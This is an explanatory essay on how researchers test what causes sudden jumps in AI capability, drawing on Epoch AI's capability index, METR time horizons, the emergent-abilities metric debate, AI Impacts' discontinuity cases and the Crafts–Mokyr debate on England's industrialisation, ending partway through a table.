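# Testing what causes sudden jumps in AI capability and social upheaval

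## Why a single history makes causes hard to test

Researchers who study technological change ask why a new capability arrived when it did and how it affected society. In artificial intelligence (AI), a jump is progress that runs well ahead of its earlier trend. An upheaval is a large social disruption, such as mass unemployment, riots or the fall of a government, which people often blame on new machines. A driver is any factor that someone holds responsible for a jump or an upheaval, and an episode is one occurrence of either. Economists, historians and AI researchers test claims about drivers by comparing past cases, fitting regressions, running experiments, tracing single episodes and scoring forecasts, but they have only one history to work with.

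AI progress, for example, sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the frontier (the best performance of any model at a given date) rose by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. People credit at least four causes.

Computing power is the oldest candidate cause. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, as it processes text, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Using this rule, Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2-72B took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 72 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens). Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, as happened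 with the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Better data can do this too. In distillation, for example, a small model trains on a larger one's outputs. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

The fourth candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards for good ones. Developers rely on it to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

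Even Epoch AI's writers give different causes for recent AI progress. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes the speed-up as "seemingly driven by reasoning models", although the best-fitting date for it is five months before the first such model came out. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively attributes the past year's gains to data, because training compute grew little in that time. It also suggests that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from a few old inventions that bring larger gains as compute grows.

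The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, so it can track progress for longer than any one test can. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3, though Epoch AI concedes that it is hard to say what underlying quantity the scores measure.

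METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, the time horizon is 22 minutes for o1-preview and 91 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released seven months later. A dashboard by Globaia shows roughly 17 hours for April 2026, with a warning that METR considers readings above 16 hours less reliable.

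### What counts as a cause

A driver caused a jump if, without that driver, the jump would not have happened, or would have come later or been smaller. The world without the driver is the counterfactual, and the driver's effect is a difference:

effect = what happened − what would have happened without the driver

Researchers can measure what happened, but they have to infer what would have happened without a given cause. Frontier ECI scores have risen 15 points a year since April 2024. If they would have continued at their earlier pace of 8 without reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning added 7 points a year. But other drivers changed too, and if compute and data alone would have raised the pace to, say, 12, then reinforcement learning added only 3. The ECI series would be identical in both cases. The earlier trend is therefore a poor estimate of the counterfactual unless everything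 else would have continued as before.

A cause in this sense need not be necessary for every event of its kind. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, gives the example that heart attacks cause deaths, although people also die of other things and many survive heart attacks. Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how precisely we describe the event. Mokyr cites the historian Gordon Craig's view that Germany would probably have unified without Bismarck, but not in quite the same way. Likewise, if OpenAI had not built a reasoning model in 2024, another laboratory might have built one in 2025. OpenAI's work would then have caused the timing of the jump and perhaps its size, but not the fact that a jump occurred.

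It also matters whether a claim is about one jump or about jumps in general. "Reinforcement learning caused the speed-up of 2024" could be true even if new training methods usually change little. Similarly, much of the emperor Frederick Barbarossa's army went home after he drowned in a river in 1190 on his way to the Third Crusade, though rivers do not usually cause armies to break up. A general tendency may also fail to explain a particular case. Heart attacks tend to kill, but a particular patient with a weak heart may still have died of pneumonia. Testing a general claim therefore requires many episodes, while testing a claim about a single jump requires detailed knowledge of that jump, with any general pattern serving only as a starting presumption.

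### Four obstacles

There are few episodes to study. Epoch AI's analysis covers 149 models, 17 of which set a new record, and finds one speed-up. Adding more models would date that speed-up more precisely, but would still leave only one episode from which to learn what causes speed-ups.

Economic historians met the same trouble with the Industrial Revolution. N. F. R. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper that reached print in 1977, considered how anyone might explain why England industrialised before France. A natural tool is a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several factors:

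Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Here Y would be the date of the decisive inventions, and the Xs would be the suspected causes. Each b is the effect of one cause when the others stay fixed, and e is an error term for whatever the Xs don't explain. Crafts dismissed the idea as impossible because he had only one observation.

There are also many possible causes. The historians whom Crafts surveyed credited England's lead to its farming, the personality of its people, growing demand, a shortage of timber, or science. When causes outnumber cases, explanations that contradict one another can all fit perfectly. Suppose there were two jumps, worth one and three years of progress (the time the earlier trend would have needed for the same gain, minus the time that passed). Compute rose by 2 units before the smaller jump and by 4 before the larger, while data rose by 1 and by 3. The formula "compute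 minus 1" gives the size of both jumps exactly, but so does "data", which leaves compute out. "Twice compute, minus data, minus 2" also fits, and it implies that more data makes a jump smaller. Crafts similarly suggested that some features historians praise because England had them may have held it back.

Adding cases helps less when they are not independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across some 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, objected that many of these societies might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common source, in which case Tylor had counted one invention many times. This objection is known as Galton's problem. If every pair among n episodes has correlation r, the n episodes carry as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so ten episodes with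 a correlation of 0.5 carry only as much as about 1.8 independent episodes.

AI laboratories copy one another quickly. Epoch AI's newsletter essay mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. DeepSeek and Google both had reasoning models out in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and Anthropic followed in February. The success of four companies with the method is decent evidence that it works, but poor evidence about what sets off a jump, because OpenAI's release probably hastened the others. Societies also learn from one another. The revolutions of 1848 spread between capitals as the news did. Crafts doubted that he could enlarge his sample with the countries that industrialised in the nineteenth century, partly because they were imitating England.

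Drivers also rise together, because a laboratory that raises more money buys more chips, data and researchers at once. If someone studies data alone, money is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make them move together. If someone puts compute and data into one regression, the two rise together, a condition statisticians call multicollinearity, and the regression cannot separate their effects.

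Worse, one driver's effect can depend on the level of another. The same essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment in which a Transformer using 10¹⁵ FLOP matched an LSTM using 6.3 times as much compute, while at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it matched an LSTM using 26 times as much. If a laboratory moves from an LSTM at the smaller budget to a Transformer at the larger one, its gain measured in LSTM compute is 30 × 26, or 780-fold. That gain can be correctly divided between the two changes in more than one way. If the bigger budget is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 30 and the Transformer for 26. If the Transformer is counted first, it accounts for 6.3 and the budget for about 124.

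### Why was England first?

Crafts's further objection concerned chance. In the account he examined, the decisive inventions were two cotton-spinning machines, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. Because both were English, historians inferred that something about England must have favoured them. Crafts asked what the error term in the regression represents. Most of his colleagues in effect treated it as ignorance that would vanish if the equation included enough factors, showing that England's win had been settled beforehand. But if invention is partly chance, the error term never vanishes. Each country then has a range of possible dates for the invention, only one of which becomes fact, and the country with the worse odds may come first. Similarly, few would conclude that Walsall, a minor football club, had a better team than Arsenal because it beat them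 2–0 in the FA Cup in the 1932–33 season.

Some evidence suggests that the contest between France and Britain was close. By figures that Crafts took from Walt Rostow, industrial output between 1700 and 1780 grew about four and a half times in France and roughly doubled in Britain, while income per head rose by 27% and 29% respectively. French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Crafts wanted to separate the question of where the Industrial Revolution happened from the question of when. He did not claim that France was the likelier winner, or that the Industrial Revolution was entirely an accident. In 1700, it may have been almost certain that somebody would make the inventions by 1800, but quite uncertain who would. Similarly, it could be almost certain that some laboratory will make a breakthrough in AI by a given date, but uncertain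 which one.

Crafts went too far, though, in claiming that we can infer nothing from the result about the odds beforehand. Suppose England's chance of winning was either 60% or 40%, and we initially think both are equally likely. England's win is 1.5 times as probable if its chance was 60%, so after seeing the win we should put 60% on England having been the favourite. The win is therefore weak evidence that England was the favourite, and the historians treated it as much stronger.

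Mokyr replies that the coin was tossed more than once, since by 1830 Britain led in a variety of industries, including papermaking, engineering and chemicals. With the odds above, ten independent wins would favour the "England was likelier" hypothesis by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Mokyr grants that this argument depends on the wins being independent, and Crafts had already given a reason to doubt that, because a lucky invention may greatly raise a country's chance of making the next. If an urn holds one English and one French ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same kind, the countries start with equal chances. Yet England wins all ten draws with probability 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

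In the urn, small initial differences grow into a wide gulf, and Mokyr points out that models with positive feedback have this property. He reports that the historian David Landes thought such growth unrealistic and held that big processes call for big causes.

A better reply names England's advantage and measures it separately from the outcome. Robert Allen, another economic historian, argued that the jenny came from England because it was profitable there. He put the return on buying one at 38% in England and 2.5% in France, against the 15% that a buyer would require. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, found the idea promising but the numbers sensitive to his assumptions. Allen assumed that the jenny ran for 40% of the day on 250 days a year. If it ran for half the day on 300 days, the French return would rise to 18%, above the 15% threshold. Allen's own wage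 data also imply that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. Profitability alone therefore cannot explain why he invented it when he did.

Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, describes the chance argument as influential and only partly tongue in cheek, but his own explanation emphasizes Britain's skilled artisans. Crafts's complaint about hindsight could apply to some of the testimony he cites. For example, the Frenchman who lamented the superiority of English workmen wrote in 1786, after the spinning jenny and the water frame had been invented. The price of English watches is better evidence because its long decline, averaging 1.3% a year in real terms, began in 1685, before either machine was invented.

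Scholars still disagree about how much of Europe's industrialisation was due to accident. Crafts (1995), in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, accepted that modern growth theory would readily find more potential in eighteenth-century Britain than in France, but did not accept that it could explain the timing of industrialisation. *The Rise of the West—or Not?* (2000) gives accident a larger role than Crafts did and denies that any factor made Europe's industrialisation even likely. The replies make it plausible that England was more likely than France to industrialise first, but they do not show that it was certain to.

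### What each method puts in place of the counterfactual

Since nobody can observe the world without the driver, each method compares the actual event with a substitute.

| Method | What it compares the actual event with |
|---|---|
| Testing for a jump | The path that the earlier trend would have followed |
| Coding cases and building truth tables | Other episodes, and cases where nothing happened, with different combinations of conditions |
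| Regression | The outcome that an equation predicts for a different level of one driver, with the others fixed |
| Rerunning history as an experiment | A new training run that differs in one ingredient |
| Tracing a single episode | The traces that each rival explanation should have left |
| Judging what would have happened otherwise | A reasoned account of the same period without the driver |
| Scoring forecasts | What people predicted before the event |

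## Deciding whether a jump happened

A claim about what caused a jump assumes that progress ran ahead of its earlier trend. To check this, researchers choose a measure and its scale, draw the earlier trend, and calculate how far later results lie above it. They then ask whether the results moved up once or began to rise faster, and whether a curve with no break fits equally well. The same data can show a large jump or a barely visible one, depending on the measure, scale and trend they choose.

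### How many years ahead?

A gain of 12 points means little to someone who doesn't know the index. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected past cases of sudden technological progress, therefore converts gains into years of progress. If the earlier trend rose by b points a year, then

years of progress = gain / b − years that passed

How far OpenAI's o1 was ahead of trend depends on which earlier models set the trend. In the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used to date the speed-up of 2024, GPT-4 (14 March 2023) scores 125.8, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024) scores 130.0 and o1 (17 December 2024) scores 142.3. A line through the first two rises 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the next 12.3 points would have taken 3.7 years. They took half a year, so o1 was 3.2 years ahead of that line. Epoch AI's own earlier trend, which draws on models back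 to December 2021, rises about 8 points a year. At that rate, the same gain would have taken 1.5 years, so o1 was only one year ahead.

A line through two models depends heavily on both their scores. In a later edition, with data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and o1 at 142.7, and o1's lead over the two-model line grows to 3.7 years. (Mistakenly pairing GPT-4's older score with o1's newer one gives 3.3.) The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were 120.8, o1 would be 1.3 years ahead; if it were 129, o1 would be nearly 16 years ahead; and if it were above 130, the line would slope downwards.

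How far ahead o1 appears also depends on the second model used to draw the line. In the older edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never held the record, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 132.3 a month earlier. A line from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro puts o1 ahead by 1.3 years. In the later edition, the May version of Gemini has only 127.2 and the higher score belongs to a September version, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did hold the record.

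The scale can matter as much as the trend. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.7 and o1 39.2. A straight line through the first two rises by 10.5 minutes a year, and o1 is 1.5 years ahead of it. On a logarithmic scale, the line rises by 1.4 doublings a year. The time horizon of o1 is 1.1 doublings above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and its lead over the line shrinks to about three months.

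| Measure | Earlier trend | o1's lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, older edition | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 |
| ECI, later edition | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 |
| ECI, older edition | 8 points a year | 1.0 |
| ECI, later edition | 8 points a year | 1.1 |
| Time horizon in minutes | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 |
| Time horizon in doublings | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 |

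Some of these rows deserve more trust than others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, so doublings are a better unit than minutes. An essay on measurement, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update oddly counts as a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. A sensible rule is to use all the earlier data, pick the scale on which they follow a straight line, and settle both choices before looking at the suspected jump.

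### A step up or a steeper slope

A jump can be a level shift, meaning a one-off gain after which progress continues at its old pace, or a slope change, meaning a lasting faster rate. A piecewise-linear equation allows for both:

y = a + b·t + L·D + c·(t − τ)·D + e

Here y is the score, t is time and τ is the date of the break. D equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The earlier trend starts at a and rises by b a year, L is the size of the level shift, c is the change in slope, and e is noise. Putting this into the formula for years of progress gives the lead s years after the break:

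years of progress = L/b + (c/b)·s

A level shift is worth the same number of years of progress whenever it is measured, while a slope change is worth more the later it is measured. Anyone who reports a slope change in years of progress should therefore give the date of measurement.

Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning models and other models show both kinds of jump, a shift in level and a faster rise. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning trend was at 137.3 and the trend for other models was at 132.6, a level shift of 4.7 points. The reasoning trend also rises faster (14.2 points a year, against 6.4), so reasoning models were 0.7 years ahead at the start (4.7 / 6.4) and would be about two years ahead one year later. The two-year figure is less certain because the lower trend stops in February 2025, after which Epoch AI counts every new model as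 a reasoning model. Laboratories may also have put less effort into other models once reasoning models worked, which would flatten the lower trend and exaggerate the gap.

Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, so the equation behind the April 2024 date sets L to zero. If the change was actually a sudden step, this kind of fit tends to show a bend that begins before the step, which is one reason not to take the date literally.

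### Testing the break

A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom. The question is whether it fits better by more than that freedom would buy. Many researchers answer with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which a lower number is better:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of values the researcher must estimate. The first part falls as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty for complexity.

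Epoch AI fitted a straight line and a broken line to its 17 record-setting models. The straight line has two values to estimate, its starting level and its slope, and the broken line adds a second slope and the date of the break. Each extra value adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the BIC, so the break is worth including only if it lowers the part of the BIC that measures error by more than 5.7. It lowered that part by about 9, which corresponds to removing some 40% of the squared error, and the total BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this drop into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are about 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should then put the probability of a break at about 85%.

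Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new samples from its records and repeated the comparison. The broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. In a similar exercise, the later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, so the pace of progress may have increased slightly or roughly tripled.

These figures probably overstate the case somewhat, because Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the best instead of choosing one in advance. If progress really followed a straight line with some noise, a test with the usual 5% threshold would wrongly find a break at a given date one time in 20. Searching more dates makes a false alarm more likely, because noise will usually produce something that looks like a bend somewhere. With ten independent dates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so testing 5,000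 of them is equivalent to running far fewer independent tests, but still more than one.

In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Donald Andrews (1993) worked out how much stricter the threshold must be when the date of the break is found by searching the data. In a simple case, the test statistic must exceed 3.84 if the date was named in advance, but must reach nearly 9 if it was found by searching the middle 70% of the data. The BIC only partly corrects for this search, because it penalizes the date as if it were one more ordinary parameter. A direct remedy is to simulate thousands of datasets with a straight-line trend, no break, and the same amount of noise as the real data, then run the entire search on each and count how many produce a break as convincing as the one found in the real data. Epoch AI's resampling instead tests whether the break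 still appears after small changes in the data.

Whether a jump shows up also depends on which curve the broken line is compared with. A broken line will fit a smoothly accelerating series better than a straight line does, even if nothing happened on any particular date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous.

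### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves. In the equations below, t is the number of years since the first observation and the other letters are values to estimate.

| Curve | Equation | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Level shift, slope change or both |
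| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break, as the BIC decides | Constant pace or a slope change |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·eᶜᵗ | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

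Epoch AI fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that it built for the purpose, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts data later than the data it was fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to the scores up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the process until the end of the data. The main measure was the typical error on scores up to six months ahead. A curve that fits noise in the earlier scores predicts later ones badly, because the noise doesn't continue.

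Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: using only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, or daily values that rise gradually from one record to the next. Its main conclusions held for all four. It also checked whether the ranking of curves changed when it dropped a single observation or a tenth of the days.

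Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across the three, with a one-off gain for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, the plain straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark tests something laboratories have not trained for, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. It also says that it has only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

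Epoch AI states further limits. On any one measure, several accelerating curves predict about as well as the split, so the study cannot determine a precise growth rate. The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power when answering. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The check on the ranking is a rough guide, not a formal test.

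Cross-validation protects against tuning a curve's values to noise, but not against choosing the curve after seeing the data. In June 2024, no one outside the laboratories could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out. The straight line's worse fit on three measures is still good evidence that progress accelerated. But because the reasoning split was chosen in hindsight, its better fit than other accelerating curves is weaker evidence that progress changed in that particular way.

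### Scoring rules that create jumps

Break tests take the scores as given, but a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. The best-known dispute about this concerns jumps with model size rather than over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Since laboratories build larger models over time, such a threshold in size would also look like a jump in time.

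Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the metric often creates the threshold. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that a model gets each right with probability p, and that the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The model then scores p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Score on the test |
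|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, yet its score stays near zero and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the sharp rise became smooth. Second, they surveyed the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. Third, they made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks by choosing a metric that also gave no partial credit.

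Wei answered that for arithmetic, the metric people care about is the one without partial credit, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the jump had a sudden cause. A model's usefulness can jump even if its underlying ability improved gradually, and a gradual driver such as growing compute is then enough to explain the jump. Researchers who want to attribute a jump to something sudden should first show that it also appears on a metric with partial credit.

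Later work suggests that the metric explains many thresholds but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token of a text. Even under metrics that give partial credit, models performed at chance on some tests until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and found that the threshold moved towards weaker models. They could use this shift to predict some thresholds before reaching them, in the best cases with as little as a quarter of the compute of the model that would cross them. An ability can also appear in one training run but not in another that differs only in its random seed.

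### Does the ECI bend its own trend?

Combining many benchmarks softens the quirks of any one scoring rule, but it introduces a new dependence on which benchmarks go in. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI borrows item response theory, which education researchers devised to compare students who had sat different exams. Its core is an equation for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

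C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark's discrimination, α, is how steeply scores climb as capability rises. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from a table of scores with many gaps, since most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this procedure may have produced the speed-up of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their discrimination is on average about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or twice without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates towards zero. If people began to give reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrived, "capability" may have come to mean something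 those models do well, and the trend would bend upwards even if nothing else had changed.

The essay extends the argument to METR's time horizon, which had seemed to be independent evidence of the speed-up. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single short actions, while most of the others, from a set called HCAST, require a series of actions. If every action in the series has to succeed, small improvements multiply, as in the ten-token example. Models' scores across all of METR's tasks began to climb faster at about the point where they had finished the easiest quarter. WeirdML V2, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, also fits this account because it is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination.

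Greater discrimination alone cannot produce a bend in the ECI, because the equation already corrects for it through α. The correction fails only if newer benchmarks also have a differently shaped curve or test a different mix of skills. Both are plausible, but the essay doesn't demonstrate either, and it concedes that the same pattern would appear if the benchmarks had become more discriminating and the index had corrected for this properly. A better check would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks from before 2024, though there may be too few of them to reveal a break. For now, the objection is a good reason not to treat the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence that progress sped up, but a weaker reason to doubt that it did.

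### The longest time horizons

METR's warnings concern the top of its scale, where any recent jump would have to appear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, so progress appeared faster even though the models were the same or nearly so. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

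METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. In a note on the method's limitations, one of its developers at METR (2026) reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. For instance, if the tasks listed at 16 hours really take eight, the newest models' time horizons would shrink by up to half, GPT-4's would stay the same, and part of the acceleration would disappear.

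The choice of statistical curve adds to the uncertainty. To estimate a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public brought it down to about seven hours. Correcting for errors in the listed task lengths might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published margins of error,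 and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices.

These corrections look smaller when converted into years of progress. Excluding the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, or about 0.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about three months of progress. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly nine months of progress. The time horizon could therefore be used to detect a two-year jump among models of that strength, but hardly a three-month one. It may not be usable for detecting jumps among the strongest models. Given METR's warning about readings above 16 hours, a rise from 16 to 32 hours would not by itself show that a jump had happened.

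## Building and coding a set of past cases

Once researchers can recognise a jump, they can collect many jumps and look for what came before them. What they find will depend on which cases they include and how they describe each one, so they should decide both before they know what the data will show.

To test the claim that new datasets set off jumps in AI capability, a researcher first defines the population, which is all the cases the claim applies to. This might be every task with a public leaderboard between 2000 and 2020, divided into three-year periods. Most periods will contain no jump, but the researcher includes them because a driver that is just as common before quiet periods as before jumps doesn't explain the jumps. The researcher then writes coding rules specific enough to limit hindsight, such as "In the previous three years, someone released a dataset at least ten times as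 large as any earlier one for this task." "There was a lot of new data" is a poor rule because a coder who knows that a jump followed will usually find some new data. Two people apply the rules without seeing each other's answers, and someone else identifies the jumps from the scores. The coders answer yes, no or unknown, and nobody later changes an unknown to a no.

Jumps are rare, so coding every quiet period may be a waste of effort. A researcher can instead keep all the jumps and draw quiet periods at random. Suppose a new dataset preceded 9 of 12 jumps, and 12 of 48 quiet periods drawn at random from 480. The odds that a new dataset came first are 9 to 3 for jumps and 12 to 36 for quiet periods, which gives an odds ratio of nine. Coding all 480 quiet periods should give about the same ratio. But jumps make up 20% of this sample and only 2.4% of all 492 periods, so the sample alone can't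 show how often jumps occur.

### Ninety suggestions and 38 trends

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies progress abruptly, as a baseline for what to expect from AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered around ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on one case at a time, often giving up when they found none. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends across 21 case studies.

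For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it was ahead of the earlier trend. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". One researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

| Kind of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one |
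|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Most of the 88 jumps failed the robustness test. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects this is only because it knows too little about earlier gins.

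Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists them as the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor found in 1987. The superconductor was 140 years ahead of trend, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive.

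These ten episodes are probably not independent. The *Great Eastern* laid the cable of 1866, and Soviet engineers designed the missile to carry a nuclear warhead. AI Impacts thinks the ship probably wasn't essential to the cable, because other ships had laid the first one. How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time also depends on the choice of curve. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the record of Royal Navy ships better.

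AlexNet, the neural network that drew many researchers to deep learning in 2012, did not qualify as a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* records that it mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet competition, where every team had mislabelled at least 25% in each of the two previous years. AI Impacts found that this result was less than ten years ahead of trend, whether it measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

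This finding is weaker than it sounds because the trend rests on only two years of competition and a ten-year threshold is very hard to reach in a fast-moving field. An improvement of nine points in one year would have counted as a jump only if errors had been falling by less than about 0.8 points a year. OpenAI's o1, at most about four years ahead on the measures used earlier, would not have counted. A threshold in years is useful for comparing AI with shipbuilding, but someone studying the causes of jumps within AI needs a lower one.

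### What AI Impacts coded about circumstances

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. A "feature" is a desirable quality that isn't the technology's main purpose, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" is closer to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of ten years or more | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
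| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 |
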